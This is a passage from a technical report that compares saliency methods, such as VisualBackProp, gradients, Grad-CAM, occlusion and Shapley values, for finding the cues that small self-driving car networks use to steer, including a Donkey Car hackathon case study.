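On very small networks, the deep layers do little to filter out irrelevant detail. Peng's network takes an image of 120 × 100 pixels after cropping, and its last feature maps have only 3 × 2 cells. Each cell depends on a patch of 77 × 77 pixels, most of the image's width. The average of these maps therefore can't separate the ceiling from the floor very well, and nearly all the detail in the final map comes from the shallower layers.

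Layers that only prepare the image, such as cropping and fixed normalisation, have no feature maps to average, so Peng's code excludes them before it starts. If the network crops the image, the map covers only the part that was kept, and the engineer must place it at the right offset on the original. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, must be turned off, or the map will change each time the program runs.

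Chi and Mu (2017), in *Deep Steering*, changed the way the layers combine. Their network processes 15 video frames at a time and includes layers with a memory of earlier frames. After each multiplication, they add the layer's average back to the product:

$$M_{l-1}=A_{l-1}\odot U_lM_l + A_{l-1}$$

In the worked example, Chi and Mu's version gives the lamp 1.6 and the lane cells 1.4 and 2.8, which rescale to 0.57, 0.5 and 1. The change matters more when the deep layer's value at the lamp is 0. The original method then gives the lamp a 0, while Chi and Mu's version gives it 1/2.8, or 0.36. Their map would therefore still show a lamp that only the shallow layers picked up, so engineers who compare maps need to know which version produced them.

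### Mismatched sizes, padding and borders

Enlarging a map of *n* cells gives *s*(*n* − 1) + *k* cells, which is sometimes one too few. The filter moves two cells at a time, and if the last row or column does not fit a whole step, the forward pass never reads it. In one of Bojarski and colleagues' steering networks, a layer reduces a width of 638 to 318, and enlarging 318 gives 637. PilotNet has the same problem in three of its five layers:

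| Enlarging from | Filter size, stride | Resulting size | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 18 | 3 × 3, 1 | 3 × 20 | 3 × 20 |
| 3 × 20 | 3 × 3, 1 | 5 × 22 | 5 × 22 |
| 5 × 22 | 5 × 5, 2 | 13 × 47 | 14 × 47 |
| 14 × 47 | 5 × 5, 2 | 31 × 97 | 31 × 98 |
| 31 × 98 | 5 × 5, 2 | 65 × 199 | 66 × 200 |

The missing row or column belongs at the bottom or the right and should be filled with zeros, because no filter covered those cells. *visual_back_prop.py* does this by passing the exact output size to the deconvolution function. Stretching the smaller map to fit would shift the highlights slightly at each layer. Some networks pad each map with a border of zeros before the convolution to stop it from shrinking. The deconvolution must then account for the same padding, or every patch will land a cell or two away from the area the filter covered.

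With 5 × 5 filters and a stride of 2, overlapping patches also leave faint stripes on the map, because rows alternately fall under three filter positions and two. Cells near the border fall under even fewer positions. An engineer can see the combined effect by running the algorithm with every average set to 1, so that the result depends only on the network's geometry.

For PilotNet's layer sizes, this calculation along the image's height gives the top row a value of 1 and the strongest rows, near the middle, a value of 47. The top ten rows average 3.8 and the middle ten 36.1. The bottom five rows get zero because the last convolutional layer receives nothing from them. A lamp near the top of the frame can therefore score about a tenth as much as it would in the middle with equally strong activations. Part of this difference is real, since pixels near the border have fewer routes to the output.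 But training can make up for fewer routes with larger weights, and VisualBackProp ignores the weights. The proof neglects the borders, which is hard to justify for PilotNet because each cell in its last convolutional layer draws on a patch almost as high as the image. A faint lamp at the top edge of a map is therefore worth testing even when the lane looks much brighter.

### Batch normalisation and other activations

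Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature map using statistics gathered during training. Bojarski and colleagues' network applies batch normalisation before each convolution and ReLU after each convolution. The program should take the maps directly after ReLU, before the next normalisation can make some values negative. It should also run the network in inference mode, as when driving, so that normalisation uses the stored statistics rather than those of the single image being visualised.

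Averaging the feature maps before normalisation gives more weight to maps with larger activations, even if normalisation then brings them all to the same scale. For example, if one map has activations of around 10 and another of around 1, the first accounts for ten elevenths of their average, even when the next layer receives both at equal strength after normalisation. Multiplying each map by the size of its normalisation factor before averaging would correct this, but the published method does not include this step.

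ReLU matters because it makes every activation zero or positive. As *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) explains, the product should then single out the pixels that contribute strongly. This does not hold for other activation functions. Tanh, for example, outputs values between −1 and 1, so strong responses of 0.8 and −0.8 from two neurons average to zero and leave a blank spot on the map. Two negative averages in successive layers also multiply to a positive score. Averaging absolute values keeps the strong negative responses, and clipping them to zero discards them, but the theory covers neither choice.

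Negative values can also come from the visualisation code. *visual_back_prop.py* standardises the deepest average by subtracting its mean and dividing by a measure of its spread. In the worked example, the mean of the deep map is 0.325. Subtracting it leaves 0.275 for the lamp's quarter and 0.075 for the lane's, so the products are 0.275, 0.075 and 0.15. After rescaling, the lamp scores 1 and the lane cells score 0.27 and 0.55, so the lamp now outranks the lane even though the network and the image haven't changed.

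### Rescaling and comparing frames

The last step gives the strongest pixel in every frame a score of 1, however weak its response was. If every product in the worked example were a thousand times smaller, the finished map would look the same. A pixel's score also depends on the rest of the frame. If the lamp's deep value rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the lane's scores would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.44 and 0.89, even though the lane had not changed. An engineer watching a video of these maps could wrongly conclude that the network had begun to respond less to the lane.

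Peng's code prints the largest value of each map before rescaling, and this value ranges from about 2,670 to 10,727 across the frames of one recording. On a common scale, the strongest pixel in the weakest frame would score 0.25, but rescaling each frame separately displays that pixel at full brightness. To compare frames, an engineer can save the raw maps and divide them all by one number, such as the largest value in the whole drive. Printing each frame's raw maximum beside its picture also helps. If the network responded to nothing in a frame, rescaling would cause a division by zero, so *visual_back_prop.py* adds a small constant to the denominator.

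Even on a common scale, one frame's map may have values four times as large as another's simply because the frame shows a better-lit part of the hall. The map is a product of activations from five layers, so its values quadruple if the activations in every layer rise by 32%. In a network with ReLU and no biases, making the whole image 32% brighter has exactly this effect, while the steering output rises by only 32%. Biases make the relationship less exact in a real network.

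Multiplication exaggerates differences within a frame in the same way. If one region's activations are twice as strong as another's in all five layers, its score is 32 times as high, and the weaker region is nearly invisible on the map. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes this as a general limit of saliency maps for driving, because they highlight only the most prominent of several factors that influence a decision. Displaying the logarithm of the raw values makes weaker regions visible again, so a lamp that scored far lower than the lane can still be listed as a cue to test.

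## Choosing among saliency methods

VisualBackProp leaves out the steering head, so its map can look the same whether a lamp pushes the car left, pushes it right or has no effect. Most other saliency methods include the head, either by working back from the steering command to the image or by changing the image and measuring how the command responds. Their maps of the same frame often conflict, partly because the methods measure different things: how the steering would respond to a slight change in a pixel, how much the pixel contributed to the command, or how covering the pixel changes the command. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance.

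### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The input gradient measures sensitivity. If *y* = *F*(*x*) is the steering command for image *x*, the score of pixel *i* is

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

Training uses backpropagation to calculate gradients for the parameters, and the same calculation can continue down to the pixels. A gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass. With PilotNet's convention that right turns are positive, a positive score means slightly brightening the pixel would steer the car further right. Many programs display only the size of the gradient, which hides the direction. For steering, it is better to keep the sign and show it with two colours.

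Raw gradient maps look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspect that the gradient of a ReLU network fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the maps:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+g_k),\qquad g_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Fifty samples take 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, using image classifiers, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, and the classifiers that Carter and colleagues studied did rely on such pixels.

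A more serious problem is that the gradient can be zero at a cue that controls the steering. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose *x* is the brightness of a lamp, currently 2. Dimming the lamp slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the lamp is missing from the map, even though switching it off would change the output by 1.

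### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

To measure contribution instead of sensitivity, an engineer has to say what the pixel is being compared with. In a linear model with weights *w*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, define the contribution of input *i* relative to a reference value $\tilde x_i$ as

$$R_i=w_i\,(x_i-\tilde x_i)$$

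Gradient times input applies this to a neural network by replacing the weight with the gradient and setting the reference to zero, so that $R_i=x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$. It takes about as much computation as the gradient alone.

The two methods can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. For example, a network might compute a steering command *y* = 0.5*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the brightness of a lamp and *x*₂ is the brightness of a strip of dark tape. Bare ceiling and bare floor both have a brightness of 1. The lamp has a brightness of 4 and the tape has a brightness of 0.1, so the steering command is 1.8.

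| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Contribution relative to a bare surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (*x*₁) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tape (*x*₂) | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The gradient ranks the tape first, and gradient times input ranks the lamp first. For a bright lamp the second ranking matters more, because the engineer cares more about what happens when the lamp goes off than when it flickers slightly. If *x*₁ fell to zero, the command would drop from 1.8 to −0.2.

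But a lamp that is off looks like the ceiling, which isn't black. Setting *x*₁ to the ceiling's brightness of 1 gives a command of 0.3, so the lamp contributes 1.5. Peeling off the tape exposes the floor, which raises *x*₂ to 1 and reduces the command from 1.8 to 0. Gradient times input almost missed the tape because it multiplies by the pixel's own brightness, as the formula in VisualBackProp's theorem does. Smilkov and colleagues also warn about this effect.

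Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, makes the comparison explicit and also deals with flat regions. The engineer chooses a baseline image *x*′, and the method averages the gradient over a series of blends between the baseline and the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the lamp that saturated at 1, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the lamp's brightness of 2 gives 1, the change in output. In general, the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 blends, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to this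 difference and using more blends if they don't. With a black baseline and a single step, taken at the real image, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

A black image is the usual baseline for image classifiers, partly because their outputs for it are near zero. A driving network may well output a turn for a black image. If it outputs −0.3 for the black image and 0.1 for the camera frame, the pixel scores add up to the difference, 0.4, so the map accounts for a much larger turn than the one the car made.

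A photograph from the same spot with the lamps off is a more useful baseline. Pixels that are the same in both pictures score zero, and the method divides the change in steering among the lamp, its reflection and any part of the floor that became darker. Blends of the two pictures also look like a room with the lamps on a dimmer, so they are closer to real camera images than a scene fading to black. The camera has to stay still with its exposure fixed, or every pixel will differ.

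### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bojarski and colleagues compared with VisualBackProp, divides up the steering command layer by layer. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to *y*. Each neuron *k* then passes its relevance *R* to the neurons *j* below it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}\,R_k,\qquad z_{jk}=a_j\,w_{jk}$$

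Here *a* is an activation and *w* is a weight, and the sum in the denominator also includes the bias. In the earlier example, where a neuron has weights of 0.9 for a lamp and 0.1 for a lane, LRP gives the lamp nine tenths of the neuron's relevance. Computing a map takes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't require a baseline image.

In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule produces the same map as gradient times input, so an engineer learns nothing new from finding that the two agree. Letzgus and colleagues describe the basic maps as typically noisy and recommend a variant, LRP-γ, that adds extra weight to positive connections. In a driving network, it makes sense to apply LRP-γ only in the lower layers, because a positive weight at the output neuron means "steer right" and the variant would exaggerate the evidence for right turns.

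Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks whose outputs are identical for every possible image, because the map depends on how the network computes its output. This is a defect for someone who wants to know only what steers the car, but less of a defect for someone debugging a particular network's layers.

### Grad-CAM for left and right turns

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight whole feature maps by their effect on the output. For feature map *A*ᵏ with *Z* cells, the method averages the gradient over all cells to get one weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

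$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass through only the layers above the chosen feature maps. Its final step removes negative values. In a classifier, a region with a negative value is probably evidence for another category, and the map looks cleaner without it.

For steering, negative values are evidence for turning left. Suppose the weighted sum is 0.3 at a lamp and −0.5 at a lane line, and the car turns left. The standard map clips negative values, so it shows the lamp and leaves out the lane line that caused the turn. The engineer should therefore run Grad-CAM for both *y* and −*y*. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same negated gradient to find regions that count against a category. The second map contains exactly what the first cut off, so a program can also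 skip the clipping and draw the signed sum in two colours. Both maps need the same scale, or weak evidence for turning right will look as strong as the evidence for turning left.

Grad-CAM on PilotNet's last feature maps can't separate a lamp from the tape below it, because those maps have only a single row of cells. The third convolutional layer's maps have 5 × 22 cells, each computed from a patch of 29 × 29 pixels, which is coarse but enough to distinguish the top of the image from the bottom.

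The other difficulty is that averaging the gradient ignores position, which changes a feature's effect on the steering. If the gradient is −0.2 in the nine left-hand cells and 0.2 in the nine right-hand cells, the average is zero and the feature map contributes nothing to the result. Yet a lamp with an activation of 3 in a right-hand cell could be adding 0.6 to the steering command. Multiplying each activation by its own cell's gradient before adding up the maps avoids this cancellation.

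The original Grad-CAM paper contains a good example of finding a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the same source but scored only 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. The team confirmed this by counting the training pictures and retraining the classifier. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and adding female doctors and male nurses raised the score to 90%.

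The team also compared Grad-CAM with maps made by covering parts of the image, which measure each part's effect directly. The rank correlation was weak, at 0.254 over 2,510 images, but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass.

Within weeks of Grad-CAM's release, jacobgil (2016) published code applying it to steering in *keras-steering-angle-visualizations*. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) traced the gradients of a steering network back to the image and found that road lines, fences, vehicles and the edge of the pavement stood out. The resulting map cannot show whether the fences were a spurious cue.

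### Weak maps on straight track

Methods that divide up the steering command have little to divide when the car drives straight, even though individual cues may still affect the steering strongly. For example, a lamp may contribute 0.50 and the lane −0.49, which leaves a command of 0.01.

The details of the method determine whether such opposing cues remain visible. LRP programs usually add the stabilising constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the lamp's relevance in this example is 0.50 × 0.01/0.11, or about 0.045. On a bend where the lamp contributes 0.50 and the lane 0.49 in the same direction, the lamp's relevance is 0.45. Its relevance is therefore ten times lower on the straight, although it contributes the same amount in both frames. If the program then rescales each frame to its own maximum, it will amplify noise throughout the straight frames.

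Input gradients and VisualBackProp maps don't fade for this reason, because neither method divides the command's value among the pixels. For the other methods, it is better to start with frames from bends.

Letzgus and colleagues argue more generally that zero is often the wrong reference value for a network that predicts a quantity. On a long right-hand bend, an engineer may want to know why the steering command is 0.08 when it is usually 0.05. With integrated gradients, the baseline can be a frame from a normal lap for which the network outputs 0.05. The two frames must show the same view, or the map will mostly show that the car was in a different place. Simply subtracting 0.05 from the output would not work, because it leaves the gradient unchanged.

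### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again. If *x*₍₋ₚ₎ is the image with patch *p* covered, the patch's score is

$$O_p=F(x)-F(x_{(-p)})$$

Occlusion needs no gradients and works with any network. Covering PilotNet's 66 × 200 pixel input one 10 × 10 pixel patch at a time takes about 140 forward passes if the patches are laid edge to edge. Moving the patch five pixels at a time takes about 470 passes and gives a smoother map. Both are easy to run on a recorded drive but too slow for a live display on a small computer.

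Covering an important region normally lowers a classifier's score, but *BEExAI* (2024) points out that a predicted quantity can move either way. For steering, a positive patch score means that the patch made the network steer further right. Patches should be ranked by the size of the change, with the sign kept to show its direction.

The result of occlusion depends on what covers the patch. A black square on a pale floor may look like tape, and the network may react to the square itself. Occlusion can also miss redundant cues. If either of two lamps is enough to produce the turn, covering them one at a time doesn't change the output, and both score zero.

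Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case by testing combinations. For *N* parts of the image, with *S* standing for each set of parts that doesn't include part *i*, the score is

$$R_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\Big[F(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-F(x_S)\Big]$$

where *x*ₛ is the image with only the parts in *S* visible. If the two lamps together produce a turn of 1, each receives 0.5. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at 15 to 20 parts. That rules out single pixels, but an engineer can group the image into lamps, reflections, tape and everything else. Four groups make 16 combinations, so 16 forward passes are enough.

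### Attention built into the network

Instead of analysing a finished network, a designer can build in a layer that produces a map every time the network runs. An attention layer gives each position *i* of the feature maps a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the features **f** by it:

$$\mathbf a_i=\alpha_i\,\mathbf f_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

With attention, the rest of the network receives only the weighted features. Displaying the weights requires no extra computation, but the designer has to train a new network, and its attention map doesn't show what the old one was using.

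A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. If the lamp's features have a weight of 0.7 but the steering head doesn't use them, the lamp has no effect on the steering command, while tape with a weight of 0.1 may determine it entirely. Kim and Canny therefore filtered their attention maps by each region's effect on the output.

In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) tried to make attention more selective in ChauffeurNet, a Waymo network that predicts the car's next positions from a drawn top-down view of the road instead of camera images. The training data covered about 60 days of driving. Adding an ordinary attention layer made the predictions less accurate, and the maps highlighted nearly everything that could conceivably matter.

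Kim and Bansal's design compresses the attended features into a single list of numbers, which limits how much information the network can pass on. Because the road layout is hard to compress, a second branch gives the network direct access to it. The resulting 50 × 50-cell attention maps concentrated on a few objects, such as a stop sign or a car ahead, and the predictions were slightly more accurate than the original network's. When Kim and Bansal removed the vehicles from one scene, the attention moved to a stop sign. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking map, though they showed it only on selected examples.

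Kim and Bansal also report failures at some intersections, where the map gave little weight to the oncoming lanes, which a driver would need to watch. They suggest that the network may have overlooked the lanes, or used them without the map showing it. The second is quite possible in this design, because information about the lanes can also reach the output through the branch for the road layout. The map alone therefore can't show whether the network is dangerous or the explanation is incomplete.

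The design doesn't transfer easily to a PilotNet-type network. Kim and Bansal could separate the road layout from the moving objects because ChauffeurNet receives them as separate drawings, but a camera image combines them. Designers have added ordinary attention layers to camera-based networks. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports that gradient maps covered more of the road ahead with these layers. In *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021), the Grad-CAM map of a network with attention highlighted a traffic light but not its red lamp.

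### What a sensible-looking map is worth

An older student project shows that how a saliency map looks can be only loosely related to how well the network steers. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, trained NVIDIA's 2016 network on Udacity's road recordings with three levels of augmentation (random changes to the training images). Light augmentation only mirrored images and cropped out the sky. Moderate augmentation added small shifts, brightness changes and rotations of up to five degrees, and heavy augmentation added large shadows and rotations of up to 30 degrees.

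| Augmentation | Steering error after 32 epochs | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.09 | Lane markings |
| Moderate | 0.10 | More of the lane markings, with more noise |
| Heavy | 0.19 | Almost blank |

Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.21, so the heavily augmented network had learned very little. Its blank map was informative, because a network whose output barely depends on the image would have small gradients everywhere and be expected to produce a blank map.

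The project's most accurate network was a much larger model, first trained to classify photographs. Its test error was 0.071, against 0.099 for the NVIDIA network, but its gradient map looked less sensible and included regularly spaced blotches. Du and colleagues suspected that the network's bypass connections had caused the blotches. They showed only a few example images, so the comparison is mainly illustrative.

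An engineer who compares saliency maps numerically can still choose a poor network. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) measured how much of the saliency fell on each side of the image in networks adapted to driving on the left. The network with the strongest shift had 75% of its saliency on the left and only 4% on the right, but it steered poorly.

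### Tools for small cars

Donkey Car's MakeMovie class can overlay a saliency map on a video of a recorded drive. When a contributor submitted a separate Grad-CAM script, a reviewer welcomed the idea but declined to merge the script, because stand-alone scripts soon stop working as the main program changes. The reviewer suggested adding Grad-CAM to MakeMovie instead.

ermolenkodev implemented NVIDIA's method for Donkey Car in *keras-salient-object-visualization*, but has since marked the code as obsolete and directs users to SHAP, a package based on Shapley values. Before relying on any of these tools, an engineer should check which output it explains. Some recipes written for classifiers use the network's largest output, which could be the throttle in a network that outputs both steering and throttle.

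### Which method to use first

For a first look at a long recording, VisualBackProp or an input gradient is usually enough. Integrated gradients with a lamps-off baseline is better for testing a specific suspicion about lighting, and occlusion is worth the extra computation on the few frames that matter most. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends gradient and activation maps for rapid inspection, and changes to the image for testing what a model relies on.

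| Method | Question answered | Resolution | Cost per frame | Dependence on the steering head | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | Where did the convolutional layers respond strongly? | Fine | One forward pass and a little more | None | Highlights cues that the head ignores |
| Input gradient | Which pixels would change the steering if they changed slightly? | Single pixels | One forward, one backward | Full | Misses saturated cues; grainy |
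| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over similar images | Single pixels | About 50 forward, 50 backward | Full | Looks cleaner without being more faithful |
| Gradient times input | How much did each pixel contribute, compared with black? | Single pixels | One forward, one backward | Full | Misses dark tape |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel contribute, compared with a chosen image? | Single pixels | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Full | Depends on the baseline |
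| LRP | How does the command divide among the pixels? | Single pixels | One forward, one backward | Full | Can fade on straight track; depends on the rule |
| Grad-CAM | Which regions push the steering in one direction? | Coarse | One forward, part of one backward | Through averaged gradients | Hides the other direction; left and right can cancel |
| Occlusion | How does the steering change when a patch is covered? | Size of the patch | One forward per patch, plus one | Full | Reacts to the cover; misses cues that back each other up |
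| Shapley values for groups | How much does each group add, across all combinations? | Size of the group | 2ᴺ forward for *N* groups | Full | Depends on the grouping and the cover |
| Built-in attention | Which features did the attention layer let through? | Coarse | No extra passes, but a new network | Indirect, through training | A large weight may have no effect; other routes stay hidden |

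## Reading the maps from a recorded drive

Ten minutes of driving at 30 frames a second gives 18,000 images, and VisualBackProp can produce a map for every one. An engineer who just browses the maps will tend to remember the striking ones. To guard against this, the engineer can follow a fixed procedure: choose frames by a rule, mark the suspect cues in each, measure how much of the saliency falls on them, and compare the result with a criterion written down beforehand.

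### Choosing the frames

The frames should cover the whole track, for example by taking five from each of 12 segments of the lap. If the car's position is unknown, the lap can be divided by time instead. Clement and colleagues logged the first and last frame of every lap in their roboracer recordings, which is enough to divide the laps this way.

Within a segment, some frames should show the usual steering command for that place, and others a recovery to the left or right. Recovery frames are the most informative about lamps, because they pair a familiar view of the ceiling with different steering. The five frames should come from different laps to avoid near-copies. The engineer then repeats the selection for each lighting condition, such as all lamps on, some lamps off, and daylight.

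This gives 60 frames per lighting condition. If a cue lights up in a fraction *p* of all frames, the chance that *n* randomly chosen frames all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a cue lights up in 5% of frames, you will miss it 81% of the time if you check only four frames. You need to check 59 frames to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

### Marking the regions and fixing the scale

In each frame the engineer outlines the lamps, the reflections and the lane lines, and counts everything else as background. The outlines are best drawn on the plain camera image before looking at the map, so that the highlights don't influence them. A brightness threshold finds most lamps automatically. The program in *Fast indoor 2D localization using ceiling lights* uses one, but it also needs a mask that limits the search to the ceiling, because windows and the car's body produce bright pixels too.

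PilotNet's first filters are 5 × 5 pixels, so a response to the rim of a lamp can spread up to four pixels beyond it on the map. Widening each outline by a few pixels captures this spread, but the added pixels need to count towards the region's area. Where a reflection covers a lane line, the overlap needs its own label because saliency there could be a response to either.

All the maps need the same colour scale. Dividing their values by the largest value in the drive can let one extreme pixel darken every picture, so it is safer to divide by the 99th percentile over all the sampled frames.

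### The region-share score

Colours on a map are hard to compare by eye, partly because a small bright lamp catches the eye more than a long faint line. A simple score replaces the impression with a number. For a region *R* that contains |*R*| of the image's *N* pixels, with raw saliency *S* at each pixel *p*, it is the region's share of the saliency divided by its share of the pixels:

$$E_R=\frac{\sum_{p\in R}S_p\,\big/\,\sum_{p}S_p}{|R|/N}$$

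Lamps with 4% of the pixels and 32% of the saliency score 8. A complete frame might look like this:

| Region | Share of pixels | Share of saliency | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 4% | 32% | 8 | 25 |
| Reflections | 5% | 15% | 3 | 20 |
| Lane lines | 6% | 30% | 5 | 16.7 |
| Background | 85% | 23% | 0.27 | 1.18 |

A score of 1 means the region receives as much saliency as its area alone would predict. The highest possible score is one divided by the region's share of the pixels, so large regions cannot score high. If the background scored 1 in this frame, it would hold 85% of the saliency, which would be alarming. The shares therefore belong next to the scores in any table of results.

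Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the score, so frames with weak and strong saliency can be compared. Logarithms are useful for display, but they change the score, so it should be calculated from the raw map. Suppose the saliency in the example is spread evenly inside the lamps and evenly outside them, with an average of 1 over the whole image. Replacing each value *S* with ln(1 + *S*) would then reduce the lamps' score from 8 to about 3.7.

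The score also needs a correction for VisualBackProp's bias towards the middle rows. If every layer of PilotNet responded equally everywhere, a strip of lamps across the top ten rows would score only 0.22. A measured score of 0.9 there is four times what the geometry alone would produce, even though it looks harmless. Dividing the measured score by the score from an all-ones run corrects for the bias.

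Averaging scores over a lap can hide a local problem. If the lamps score 8 in one segment and 0.5 in the other eleven, the average is 1.1. The scores should stay separate for each segment and lighting condition, and frames without a visible lamp should count as missing, not as zero.

### Deciding beforehand what would count

The engineer should write down what will count as suspicious before computing the maps, because almost any set of maps contains something that looks suspicious in hindsight. One possible rule flags the lamps as a possible shortcut if their corrected score exceeds 2 in at least four of the five frames from any segment, or if they receive more saliency than the lane lines in at least a tenth of all frames. These thresholds are a matter of judgment. Lamps that meet either condition then need an intervention test, because the maps can highlight a bright lamp that the network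 doesn't use.

A second network, trained on random steering angles, can serve as a control. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) made this comparison with a model car in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*. For a view of their indoor track, the VisualBackProp map of the network trained on real steering angles highlighted the edge of the road, and they concluded that the maps depend on what a network has learned. They showed this for only one image. The same comparison would be useful for lamps: if they score 8 in both networks, the score may reflect their contrast more than anything learned about steering.

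### The Donkey Car at the 2019 Pixmoving hackathon

The fullest account of a small car whose maps exposed spurious cues comes from a team of three who raced a Donkey Car in Guiyang, China, in May 2019, at a hackathon hosted by the self-driving start-up Pixmoving. The car carried a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and had driven well on a scaled-down practice track in Hong Kong. The race track lay on a glossy floor with moving shadows and patches of sunlight, and its lane lines were hard to see.

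The team's baseline network, trained by behavioural cloning, failed whenever the car met shadows or reflections. It sometimes failed when the only apparent change was people moving in the background. Because the track stayed the same, this was an accidental intervention test, and it gives good evidence that the network depended on the background, although people can also cast shadows or block reflections.

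The team first tried to fix the network itself:

- They gave it four consecutive greyscale frames instead of one colour image.
- They added an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from frame to frame, and had it process seven frames at a time.
- They trained a network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, and used its weights as the starting point for training on the real recordings.

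None of these changes helped much, and the car still struggled to complete a lap. All three left the spurious cues in the training images, so a network could still use them to reduce its error.

The team then computed heatmaps showing where the feature maps activated most strongly. Their description of the method fits VisualBackProp, though they did not name it. The frames came from two days with different light and reflections. The highlights lay almost entirely on background objects and sunlight, and almost never on the lane lines. The same recordings had served as training data, so unfamiliar scenes can't explain the pattern.

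The team next tried removing the glare from the images. An edge detector failed to find the lane line under strong sunlight, and colour thresholds did not isolate the lines well either. The glare was easier to isolate, so the team's program selected the glare pixels by colour and filled them with the average pixel value. With this step the car crossed the sunlit patches and completed a full lap, while cars trained on raw images went round in loops when they met strong glare. Masking removed only one spurious cue, however, and the car still failed when people walked near the track, when someone moved a background object, or when the sunlight faded towards evening.

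The most successful remedy was style transfer, a technique that repaints an image in the style of another picture while keeping its layout. The team repainted the training images in three styles, two of them taken from *The Scream* and *The Starry Night*. This strengthened the lane lines and smoothed the textures of the floor and background. A network trained on both the original and repainted images could handle moved objects and changed reflections that the earlier networks could not. On the same recordings as before, its heatmaps were concentrated much more on the lane lines, though they still sometimes highlighted the background.

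The team also spent hours labelling about 130 images by hand to train a separate network to extract the lane lines. The network produced only blank images, and the team ran out of time to fix it.

| Car | Best lap |
|---|---|
| Best hand-programmed car | About 8 s |
| Winner, with a plain network trained on carefully collected data | 9.75 s |
| The team's car, fourth of 11 | 12.67 s |

The lap times are weak evidence of robustness because each team had unlimited attempts and only its fastest lap counted. The best times also came when the sun was behind clouds and the area around the track was clear, so a network that relied on the background could have done well.

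The team's blog post contains no controlled comparison. It does not report how many laps each network attempted or completed, and the light changed between attempts. Style transfer also enlarged the training set, which may have helped by itself. The team compared the heatmaps by eye. Region-share scores for the same frames before and after would have shown how large the shift was and whether the remaining background highlights were confined to one part of the track.

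### Ceiling lamps

There seems to be no published case of a small driving network that learned to steer by ceiling lamps. The lamp examples in this report are invented, and the nearest documented case is the sunlight reflections in Guiyang. It is still reasonable to suspect lamps, because they reveal the car's position so precisely that a hand-written program can use them to race.

That program keeps working when a lamp burns out or someone adds one, because it fits a whole grid of lamps at once. A network that had learned to turn when it saw one particular lamp could fail after either change. The program still depends on the ceiling having a regular grid, however. Its developer reported in 2021 that a renovation had removed the entire ceiling of the usual racing venue, and he did not know whether the grid would still be there when racing resumed.

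### Colour and depth on a roboracer car

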